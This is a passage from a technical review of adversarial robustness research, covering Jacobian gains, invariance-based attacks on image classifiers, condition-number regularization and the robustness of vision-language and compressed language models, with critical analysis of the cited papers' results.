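| block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the lowest gain gave the best attack. Gains at different layers aren't directly comparable, because later layers can shrink or remove a large change in an earlier one. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between gain and vulnerability across networks, since ResNet50 has much lower gains than the VGG networks and was harder to fool. But VGG-16 has higher gains than VGG-19 in the layers they list, and the best pattern for VGG-16 changed fewer labels (52% against 60%).

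The most effective patterns look like dense collections of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these patterns disrupt the edge detection common to the early layers of many networks, which would explain why the patterns transfer between networks. The experiment shows that strongly amplified directions can change many labels, but not that attacks designed to change labels follow those directions.

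### Do ordinary attacks find the same directions?

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, address this with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns an attack that tries to move the scores as far as possible from their original values. If every allowed perturbation stays within one linear region of a ReLU network, then f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ. With ℓ2 norms, the largest change the attack can achieve is

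max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖J(x)δ‖ = ε σ_max(J(x))

Adversarial training against this attack is therefore the same as penalizing σ_max(J(x)) at each training image. If the step size is very large, each attack step also matches a step of power iteration, because it multiplies by J and then by Jᵀ. Roth and colleagues prove the same equivalence for other combinations of norms.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual attack on the cross-entropy loss, which can move an input in a different direction. For the matrix A, the attack that changes the scores most moves the input along (1, 1) and changes no labels, while the attack on the cross-entropy loss moves it along (1, −1).

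The two kinds of attack seem to have more in common in trained networks. Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it through the cross-entropy loss. At 200 test images, the resulting perturbations aligned strongly with the Jacobian's highest-gain singular vectors and less with the others. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.018 with any one singular vector, so a perturbation can align with one clearly more than chance would predict even if most of its length lies in other directions.

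This Jacobian describes the last hidden layer, not the scores. The final weight matrix determines which changes in that layer affect the label, so the result doesn't show that attacks follow the top singular vector of the whole network. It does suggest that, unlike in A, the directions that change this network's labels are among those that change its internal features most. A plausible reason is that training a network to separate the classes tends to amplify the differences between them.

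Roth and colleagues also tested whether a direct penalty on σ_max(J(x)) could replace adversarial training. They adjusted the strength of each method to give roughly the same standard accuracy, which was 83.6% with adversarial training and 84.6% with the penalty, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training. Both methods greatly reduced the singular values at test images, and the two networks were equally robust to a ten-step attack. A wide residual network gave the same result, with standard accuracies of 91.8% and 91.3%.

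A penalty on the largest singular value of each weight matrix lowered standard accuracy to 81.5% but hardly changed the Jacobian's singular values or the network's robustness. The penalty acts on the product of these largest singular values, an upper bound on the network's gain that can be far above the actual gain near real images.

The theorem's equivalence also held approximately beyond a single linear region. In the networks trained with either successful method, the Jacobian at an image still approximated the network well for perturbations as large as those used in training. In the ordinary network, σ_max rose as the input moved away from the image, so the Jacobian at the image underestimates how strongly that network responds to a full-sized attack.

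## How much do trained networks fail to notice, and does adversarial training make it worse?

A classifier with more inputs than scores must give identical scores to some pairs of very different inputs. This would do little harm if those inputs were all meaningless patterns. To test whether trained networks also ignore changes that people care about, researchers have constructed pairs of images that a person would label differently but a network would label the same. They have also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, because training a network to ignore small changes could make it ignore meaningful ones too.

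### Replacing an image behind fixed scores

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that let them keep an image's class scores and replace all the other information about the image. It uses an invertible network F, which turns the d numbers of an image into d other numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. The first C outputs, z_s, are the scores for the C classes, and the classifier ignores the other d − C outputs, z_n. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19 and the 30.4% of ResNet18, two standard networks.

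The attack takes the scores z_s of one image and the ignored outputs z̃_n of another, and computes

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

The new image looks like the second image but has exactly the same scores as the first, because F maps it back to the numbers it came from. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the content of the picture changed completely, and almost any content could be combined with any set of scores.

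The invertible design guarantees that x* exists, but not that it looks like a natural image, so the main finding is that it does. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in ResNet152, which has no inverse. They used gradients to search for an image whose scores matched those of another image, and found an approximate match.

More training data might not help. In a simpler task, the network classified points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the ignored outputs z_n, didn't have this weakness for the same points, so z_n contained the information missing from the network's scores.

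Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, minimizing the loss doesn't require the network to use any others. To demonstrate this, they added clues to the MNIST training digits and removed or scrambled them in the test digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the digit, and in the other, each digit had its own type of background texture.

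They also proposed a remedy, which trains a second classifier to predict the label from z_n while the network learns to prevent this:

loss = cross-entropy of the scores − cross-entropy of the second classifier

The network minimises this loss and the second classifier maximises it, which pushes information about the label out of z_n and into the scores. A further term keeps the training stable. These are the error rates on the altered test digits:

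| Clue in the training digits | ResNet, usual loss | Invertible network, usual loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new method with a different architecture. For the invertible network alone, the new loss lowered the error by 22 points with the pixel clue and 14 with the texture clue. The effect was clearer on ordinary MNIST digits, where changing z_n could turn almost any digit into any other without changing the scores under the usual loss, but changed only the digit's style under the new one.

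### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a method that works on any network with usable gradients. A level set contains all the inputs that give a class the same confidence, which is the probability that the network assigns to it. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the confidence in "goose" high. Each step has five parts:

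1. Find the difference between the target and the current image, Δx = x_t − x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss for the source class.
3. Remove the component of Δx along g, which leaves Δx − (g·Δx/‖g‖²)g, and add 1% of the result to the image.
4. Add a small correction that lowers the loss, limited to 0.002 per pixel value.
5. Stop if the confidence is more than 0.2 below that of the source image. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

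Suppose that in a linear model the source class leads by x₁, the source image is (1, 0) and the target is (−1, 10). The gradient lies along the first input, so without the correction in part 4, the algorithm changes only the second input and approaches (1, 10). This point is 10 away from the source but has the same lead, so the model is insensitive to this large change. The point is also only 2 away from the target, and (2, 0) is the shortest perturbation that gives the target the source's lead. In any linear model, the algorithm approaches the target plus the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that does this. The same point is therefore both evidence of undersensitivity relative to the source and an ordinary adversarial example relative to the target.

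The results for an ordinary ResNet-50 also fit both descriptions. The final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square distance of 0.008, or about two brightness levels out of 256. That is close to the 0.0065 that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet.

The new finding is that the final image is connected to the source. When Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the two images in varying proportions, confidence in the source class averaged 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the source. They also ran a standard attack on 1,000 pairs of images, altering one image in each pair slightly so that the network gave it the other's class. Between the altered image and the other one, median confidence in that class fell almost to zero. Standard attacks therefore seem to find isolated regions of high confidence, while Level Set Traversal finds long arms that extend from the source towards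 images of every other class tested. Confidence collapses just past the end of each arm.

Avoiding the gradient slowed this search only slightly. Without that constraint, each step would cover 1% of the remaining distance, and 300 steps would shorten it by a factor of about 20. Between steps 100 and 400, the average distance to the target fell from 0.141 to 0.008, a factor of 18. Such a small slowdown is plausible because each step avoids only one direction out of 150,528.

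The correction in part 4 is still necessary because the directions in which the confidence is flat change as the image changes. Without it, the search ended at an average distance of 0.093 from the target. With corrections limited to 0.0002 per pixel value, about a twentieth of a brightness level, the search got as close as 0.007.

### The same search after adversarial training

Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the search on a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S (a vision transformer), both adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. For about 1,000 source images with five targets each, they measured how close the final images came to their targets. They also measured the average confidence in the source class over triangles whose corners were the source and two of the final images.

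| Network | Root-mean-square distance to target | Largest pixel difference | Source confidence | Mean confidence on lines | Mean confidence over triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

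The searches on the adversarially trained networks ended further from their targets. We would expect this, because a network that labels every image within 4/255 of a terrier "terrier" can't label any of those images "goose". For the adversarially trained DeiT-S, traces of the source were visible in the final images.

The results for the triangles are mixed. Adversarial training raised the mean confidence for ResNet-50 from 0.56 to 0.83, although confidence in the source images fell. For DeiT-S, it lowered the mean confidence from 0.68 to 0.59. As a share of the source confidence, the mean rose from 57% to 94% for ResNet-50 but hardly changed for DeiT-S, going from 80% to 78%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably exacerbates under-sensitivity", but acknowledge that the trend is less apparent for DeiT-S.

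Part of the increase for ResNet-50 could come from the shape of the triangles. A search that ends further from its targets covers an area closer to the source, where high confidence is easier to maintain. When Balasubramanian and colleagues stopped the search on the ordinary ResNet-50 after 100 steps, the mean confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.56 after 400. After 200 steps the distance was 0.052 and the mean confidence was 0.70, and after 300 steps they were 0.019 and 0.61. The adversarially trained network's distance of 0.029 falls between these two, so the difference in distance seems to explain up to half of the increase. It can't explain the result for DeiT-S, where the distance grew but the confidence fell.

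Results on CIFAR-10 are no more decisive. An ordinary network had a mean triangle confidence of 0.86, and three adversarially trained ones had 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79. Each adversarially trained network's figure is higher than its confidence in the source images, probably because the algorithm's corrections raise the confidence during the search. In these networks, the searches also ended more than five times as far from their targets as in the ordinary network. Points inside a triangle are blends of three pictures and may have no correct label, so high confidence there is weaker evidence of a fault than high confidence that a picture of a terrier shows a goose.

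Balasubramanian and colleagues doubt that a simple remedy will work, because the arms they found extend towards every other class they tried. More training on geese and terriers could help if the network confused geese only with terriers. Training on the results of the search would also take a lot of computation. For 100 images, 400 steps of the search took about 102 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 25 seconds for a standard attack with 100 steps.

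### When the perturbation limit is too large

Adversarial training can also teach a network wrong answers if the limit ε allows changes that alter an image's true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image dataset for which strongly robust networks existed. Their attack, which doesn't use the network, slightly rotates and shifts training digits of other classes to find a close match for a given digit. It then moves the given digit towards that match as far as ε allows.

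Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. When an automated attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, people gave 21% of the altered digits a new label, and this rose to 37% with changes of up to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and people gave 88% of these a new label. The automated attack therefore greatly underestimates how many digits can change class within that limit.

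Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the altered digits. Among digits that people relabelled after changes within a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. At 0.4, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that limit, agreed 8% of the time. These comparisons use 21 automatically generated examples at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, but the gaps are large, and a separate attack that limits the number of changed pixels gave a similar ranking.

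Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, provably no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move the network away from the original label. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples, but its labels matched people's on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. The second figure fits better with people having changed 37% of the labels. On the handmade examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the original label it guarantees is often wrong for the changed image.

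In a series of adversarially trained networks, those trained with a larger perturbation limit ε agreed with people less often, and even those trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. The loss of sensitivity also extended beyond the training limit, where robustness to ordinary attacks usually ends. Networks trained at ε = 0.2 were more vulnerable than an undefended network to label-changing perturbations of 0.3 or more.

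For photographs, the common limits are smaller. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 32/255, four times the 8/255 limit used by RobustBench, could turn CIFAR-10 images of one class into another. For ImageNet, they cite a pattern of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. They expect the problem to become visible on photographs once networks can be made robust to larger changes.

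### Robust features that don't define the class

A network can learn to ignore a real change of class without losing accuracy on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain that standard datasets contain features that predict the label and are hard to disturb, but don't define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8, although it would presumably be a poor one across all the ways a person could write digits.

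They describe this with a simple model. The true label is the sign of x₁, which is either ½ or −½. A second input, x₂, is 1 or −1, and across all inputs its sign matches the label only slightly more than half the time. In a tidied-up dataset, the two almost always match, so a classifier that uses only x₂ is nearly perfect on the test set. It is just as accurate under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can flip the sign of x₂. But a change of slightly more than ½ in x₁ can reverse the true label while the classifier's output stays the same.

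Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the more concrete example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so the rounding hardly affects ordinary digits and makes the classifier robust to ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.5. But strokes drawn in a grey just below 0.5 disappear, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

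### Why this is not a condition-number problem

The compromise that Balasubramanian and colleagues derive for linear maps depends on a fixed ratio between the largest and smallest gains, but the argument about the perturbation limit doesn't depend on the gains. A network trained to answer "3" everywhere within ε of a 3 gets any genuine 5 in that region wrong. This happens even if all the network's singular values are equal, so lowering ε would help but lowering the condition number wouldn't.

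Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) also point out that the largest and smallest singular values of a general matrix can vary independently, so reducing a model's oversensitivity doesn't have to make its weakest responses weaker.

Another of their examples separates the two faults, using a classifier that tells spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 apart in 500 dimensions but ignores ten of the inputs. Its accuracy on a finite test set is still close to 100%, because those ten inputs usually contribute only about 2% of a point's squared length. An attacker who changes only those inputs can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one, a distance of about 0.7, without changing the classifier's answer. Starting from the outer sphere, an attacker can change the answer while keeping the point on that sphere. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so testing for only one fault would make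 half the data look safe.

An overly large limit explains the MNIST results well, but probably not the ResNet-50 results. The ResNet-50 limit of 4/255 is a quarter of the change that made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes that small should rarely alter what a photograph shows. Adversarial training may instead have made the network insensitive to changes well beyond the limit, as it did on MNIST. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no singular values for these networks, so the role of the condition number remains unknown.

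Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found that two images of different classes with nearly the same scores are hard to find in robust networks but easy to find in ordinary ones. This doesn't contradict the results on MNIST, because the scores can change a lot while the label stays the same. Adversarial training may therefore make the scores more informative and the labels less responsive.

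### Training against both faults

If a network relies on robust features that don't define the class, one remedy is to make those features useless during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this by slightly rotating and shifting digits before adding the adversarial noise. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on digits with altered labels, but when the noise limit was large, they still did worse than an undefended network.

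A more direct approach is to train on both kinds of adversarial example, with the correct label for each. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that a convolutional network can become relatively robust to both if it trains on them at the same time rather than one after the other. The method needs labels from people because the earlier algorithm for generating label-changing examples didn't label them correctly. Labelling by hand makes the method expensive to apply to large image collections.

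### Comparing a network's gains with human vision

Another way to identify faults is to compare a model's most and least sensitive directions with people's. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino et al., 2017) does this using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how well an observer could detect each small change to an image from a model's noisy response. If the noise is equally strong and independent in every output, this matrix is proportional to JᵀJ, where J is the model's Jacobian. The distortions that should be most and least visible are then J's right singular vectors with the largest and smallest gains.

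The model also predicts how strong each distortion must be before a person notices it. Along these two directions, the threshold is inversely proportional to the gain. If κ is 100, a person should need a change 100 times as large in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one. Berardino and colleagues tested these predictions by adding the distortions to images and measuring how strong they had to be for people to see them. If people detect both equally easily, the model's gains match human vision poorly, at least for that image.

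*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) summarises the results for models that included deep networks and simpler models of early vision, all fitted to people's ratings of image quality. The models fitted the ratings equally well, but their most and least visible distortions differed considerably, as did people's judgements of how severe those distortions were. Agreement with people on ordinary distortions therefore did not ensure agreement in the extreme directions. The test compares only those extremes, so it can't distinguish two models that differ only in the directions between them. It also measures how visible a distortion is, rather than how much it matters for the label. People can easily see grain in a photograph of a goose and still call it a goose.

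### Vision-language models that ignore the image

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder converts an image into vectors, and a language model uses them with a written question to produce an answer. The model can be undersensitive to changes in the image because the question alone often suggests a likely answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six of these models by blurring the part of the image that each question was about. It measured how much the blur changed the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. A response counted as insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05. For a yes-or-no answer, a divergence of 0.05 is roughly a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78%. Across three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of the responses were insensitive. In a test of one model on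 200 questions, 41.5% of the responses were insensitive when the relevant region was blurred, and 6% were when the whole image was blurred.

Blurring the images did change the encoder's output. For 83 insensitive examples, a simple classifier trained on each model's encoder output could distinguish blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder but doesn't affect the answer. However, guessing would give the classifier 50% accuracy, and a detectable blur doesn't necessarily change the correct answer. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, the correct answer is still that there is a spoon. On one set of questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 10.5% of its least sensitive answers wrong and none of its most sensitive ones.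 On another set, the least sensitive answers were more accurate than the most sensitive ones.

Replacing the object gives stronger evidence, because the correct answer then changes. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used generated images that replaced the object in the question with a different one, so a model should never have answered "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 63% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 50% of the time, while four newer or larger models ranged from 27% to 37%. The paper also let models answer "unknown". None of the five models tested chose this answer when there was no image, although two chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise. All of these models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

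Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the point at which visual information is lost. In three models, they could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of the language model, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. To test whether this was causal, they swapped internal states between runs, and only the late states could change the answer. Many answers also stayed the same as the image was blurred more and more, and the benchmarks still counted them as correct.

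Zhou and colleagues recommend training and testing models on questions that require the relevant visual detail to answer correctly. Zhang suggests retraining with more weight on the examples where a model's response is insensitive, but has not tested whether this works.

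## Does a lower condition number make a network more robust?

Several groups have trained networks to have lower condition numbers, and most report higher accuracy under attack. They usually do this because the condition number bounds proportional changes in a linear map's output, and they apply that bound to each layer. This is a weak reason for a classifier, because a linear classifier with κ = 100 can have the same adversarial examples as one with κ = 1. Lowering the condition number could still improve robustness in practice.

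### Pushing the singular values together

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each layer, the penalty is based on

λ(WᵀW − I)

where W is the layer's normalised weight matrix and λ sets the strength. The expression is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so that all the nonzero singular values of W are 1. Singh and colleagues used a larger λ for layers with higher condition numbers. They chose the values by looking at condition numbers and validation accuracy, not at accuracy under attack, so they did not tune the penalty to the test.

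They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Their main attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method. These are the results for the convolutional network on MNIST:

| Training | Highest κ of any layer | Standard accuracy | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 99.2% | 79.1% | 2.4% |
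| Ordinary with penalty | 3.7 | 99.2% | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial | 121.8 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial with penalty | 23.5 | 99.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

The penalty improved accuracy under the weaker attack without reducing standard accuracy. But the condition number is a poor guide to which network is more robust. Adversarial training raised the highest κ about sevenfold, yet the resulting network withstood the attack far better than either network trained without it. The fully connected network showed the same pattern. With adversarial training, its highest κ was 1,192 and its accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 33.6%, compared with 251 and 16.0% with the penalty alone.

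The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt the attack, because accuracy rose from 96.6% to 97.9% as ε grew from 0.1 to 0.3. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, since a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The single-step attack must therefore have missed harmful perturbations, and the gain from 87.3% to 97.9% may only reflect resistance to this attack.

Singh and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which repeats a small step, but they report results only for networks without adversarial training. At ε = 0.1, the penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 20.5% to 46.4%. At ε = 0.15, it raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 3.2%. So the penalty helped against this attack, but only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes.

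### Low-rank layers with nearly equal singular values

Savostianova and colleagues impose a limit on κ instead of encouraging a low value. They work with low-rank layers, which save memory and computation by writing each weight matrix as

W = USVᵀ

Here U and V are tall, narrow matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1, and S is a small square matrix. The nonzero singular values of W are those of S, so they are quick to compute. The method, CondLR, minimises the ordinary loss. After each training step, it computes the singular values of S and moves any outside a narrow band to its nearest edge. The band is centred on the root mean square of these singular values, s. If κ may be at most 1.1 and s is 1, the band runs from about 0.952 to 1.048.

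Savostianova and colleagues tested CondLR on MNIST with LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10 with the larger VGG16. They compared it with ordinary training, plain low-rank training, and two methods that keep full-size weight matrices but force κ to be 1 (Cayley SGD and Projected SGD). The low-rank networks in this table have half the parameters of the full-size ones. "Attacked" means perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.06 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10.

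| Method | κ of each layer | MNIST | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no limit | 99.1% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Cayley SGD | 1 | 98.7% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Projected SGD | 1 | 96.7% | 62.6% | 85.8% | 41.2% |
| Plain low-rank | no limit | 98.7% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR | 1 | 98.8% | 95.8% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR | at most 1.1 | 98.7% | 96.7% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
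| CondLR | at most 1.5 | 98.7% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 48.8% |

When Savostianova and colleagues removed half of the parameters, CondLR was more accurate than plain low-rank training in every test under attack. With κ at most 1.1, it was also more accurate than the full-size network. When they removed 80% of the parameters, CondLR still beat the other low-rank methods, but its best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 42.4%, below the full-size network's 46.4%.

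The perturbations were small, with a CIFAR-10 limit of 0.006, about a fifth of the 8/255 that RobustBench uses. A single-step attack also gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. The results therefore show an improvement against weak attacks. Savostianova and colleagues did not combine the method with adversarial training.

Even against these attacks, robustness did not always increase as κ fell. On CIFAR-10, all three methods with κ = 1 did worse than ordinary training, and CondLR did better with a limit of 1.5 than with a limit of 1. The two full-size methods with κ = 1 both force all the nonzero singular values of every weight matrix to be 1, so they match in σ_max as well as in κ. Yet their accuracies under attack on MNIST were 95.0% and 62.6%. The layers' singular values can't explain that difference, so it must come from something else, such as the directions of the singular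 vectors or the margins.

A high condition number also did not always mean a less robust network. Savostianova and colleagues plotted κ for the layers of LeNet5 during training with 80% of the parameters removed. It reached roughly a thousand with plain low-rank training and rose into the millions with DLRT, another low-rank method. DLRT was still more robust, with 90.7% accuracy at ε = 0.06 against 86.9% for plain low-rank training.

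Low condition numbers might help in a different way, by making low-rank networks easier to train. The updates for U and V use the inverse of SSᵀ or SᵀS, so very small singular values can make training unstable. When Savostianova and colleagues started training from badly conditioned layers, CondLR and DLRT still performed well, while the other low-rank methods did dramatically worse. A poorly trained network may do worse under attack simply because it does worse in general.

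What these condition numbers measure is also somewhat unclear for convolutional layers. Both groups calculate κ from a matrix whose rows or columns are the layer's filters, not from the matrix that maps the layer's whole input to its output. For example, a filter with weights (½, ½) averages neighbouring pixels. As a matrix with one row, it has a single singular value of about 0.71, so κ = 1. But sliding the filter along a row of pixels leaves a uniform row unchanged and turns the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 into zeros. The gain of the actual operation therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

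### A condition-number penalty without σ_min

Pruning is another way to shrink a network. It sets individual weights to zero, and a pruned network often loses robustness when few weights remain. Feng and colleagues attribute this to ill-conditioned weight matrices. Their method, TSCNC, removes the weights that matter least to the loss on adversarial examples, then trains the rest adversarially with an added penalty. For layers W₁ to W_L, the penalty is

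λ Σ log(0.0001 + ‖W_l‖_F²)

where λ is 0.001 and the sum runs over the layers.

Of the studies that penalise or limit κ, this one has the strongest attacks. It tests perturbations of up to 8/255 and includes AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks designed for reliable evaluation. Feng and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty:

| Weights removed | Attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
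|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Repeated gradient steps | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | AutoAttack | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | Repeated gradient steps | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| 95% | AutoAttack | 45.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the method's advantage over its competitors seems to come from the penalty. With 90% of the weights removed, two earlier pruning methods, HYDRA and MAD, had robust accuracies of 49.2% and 49.5% under AutoAttack, about the same as TSCNC without the penalty. With 95% removed, they did better than TSCNC without the penalty, at about 47.5% each. TSCNC with the penalty had a standard accuracy of 89.6% at 90% pruning and 84.9% at 95%. Feng and colleagues don't report standard accuracy without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered it.

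But lowering this penalty does not necessarily lower κ. Every singular value contributes to the Frobenius norm, so the penalty falls when any of them shrinks, including the smallest. Halving every weight in a layer reduces its term by log 4, or about 1.39, and leaves κ unchanged. The penalty can even be lower for the worse-conditioned of two matrices. The logarithm is about 0.69 for diag(1, 1), which has κ = 1, but close to zero for diag(1, 0.01), which has κ = 100.

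Feng and colleagues argue that the penalty can keep κ from growing too large because the squared Frobenius norm is at least σ_max², but this limits only σ_max, the numerator of κ. They also report that κ stayed low while they trained a VGG-16 network, but this could be a side effect of shrinking the weights. The penalty's gradient pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, much like the weight decay already common in training. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of shrinkage helps heavily pruned networks, but it doesn't show that a lower κ is the reason.

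They also offer a theorem connecting κ to the Lipschitz constant L of the difference between two class scores near an input:

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ

Here ‖W‖ is σ_max. Feng and colleagues infer that κ must rise sharply when pruning makes ‖W‖ very small, but they don't account for L shrinking too. For a linear layer, the difference between two scores has a gain of at most √2‖W‖, so the left side is at most √2/2, or about 0.71. Since κ is always at least 1, the inequality holds for every matrix and does not imply that κ rises.

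Rearranged as an upper bound, the theorem gives L ≤ 2κ‖W‖. This is always looser than L ≤ √2‖W‖, and it becomes looser as κ grows. The unnecessary factor of κ enters the proof when Feng and colleagues use the bound on proportional changes to derive ‖δy‖ ≤ κ‖W‖‖δx‖, even though the definition of ‖W‖ already gives ‖δy‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖δx‖.

### Is low rank infinitely bad, or an improvement?

Feng and colleagues count the condition number of a low-rank matrix as infinite. By contrast, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) argue in *Decomposed Trust* that compressing a language model by dropping small singular values raises the smallest remaining one, which lowers the condition number and so can make the model more robust.

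The two papers use different definitions. Suppose a layer has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and we drop the smallest:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1, 0.5, 0.01 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Condition number | 100 | infinite |
| Nonzero condition number | 100 | 2 |
| Gain along v₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Gain along v₃ | 0.01 | 0 |

The layer's behaviour has hardly changed, even though it is infinitely worse by one measure and 50 times better by the other. For any input change of length 1, the two layers' responses differ by at most 0.01, and the largest gain is the same as before. The layer can't have become much less sensitive to an attack, though it no longer responds at all to changes along v₃.

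Feng and colleagues define κ only for full-rank matrices, which may be rectangular. A linear digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten scores can therefore have a finite κ even though at least 774 independent input directions have no effect on its scores. If pruning sets one row of its matrix to zero, the rank falls from 10 to 9 and κ becomes infinite, but the null space grows only from 774 dimensions to 775.

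Savostianova and colleagues use the nonzero condition number, as Asante and colleagues do, but they found that low rank makes it much higher. Their result differs because they trained low-rank networks from scratch. Dropping the smallest singular values of a finished matrix can never raise its nonzero condition number, but training a low-rank matrix can, because its nonzero singular values can move apart during training. Savostianova and colleagues suggest that some of them grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

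The harm from truncation depends on how much the classifier needs the removed directions. In the two-input matrix A = ½[[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]], only the direction with gain 0.01 can change the label. Setting that singular value to zero gives ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]]. The ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value falls from 100 to 1, the minimum, but the two scores are now equal for every input and can't distinguish the classes.

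This matters for the evidence from Asante and colleagues, who measure robustness by the drop in accuracy between ordinary sentences and altered versions of them. A model that guesses is about equally accurate on both, so its drop is about zero. They compressed a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model in nine ways and tested each version on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was smaller than the original model's in 19 of the 27 comparisons, but in only 3 of the 9 on the last task. In three cases, the compressed model was slightly more accurate on the altered sentences than on the ordinary ones.

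Asante and colleagues don't give the compressed models' accuracy on the unaltered sentences, so a small drop in accuracy on the altered ones could mean either that a model is robust or that it does poorly on both. For Qwen-2.5 7B, strong compression reduced the drop on duplicate questions from 63.4 percentage points to 0.02, which would be a large gain in robustness if the model stayed accurate on the unaltered sentences. On a separate set of moral judgements, the equivalent compression cut the LLaMA-2 model's accuracy from 52.9% to 12.8% when the prompt contained no examples, which suggests that compression damaged the model. The altered sentences also came from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure the worst an attacker could do to each compressed model.

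### Predicting which images are easy to attack

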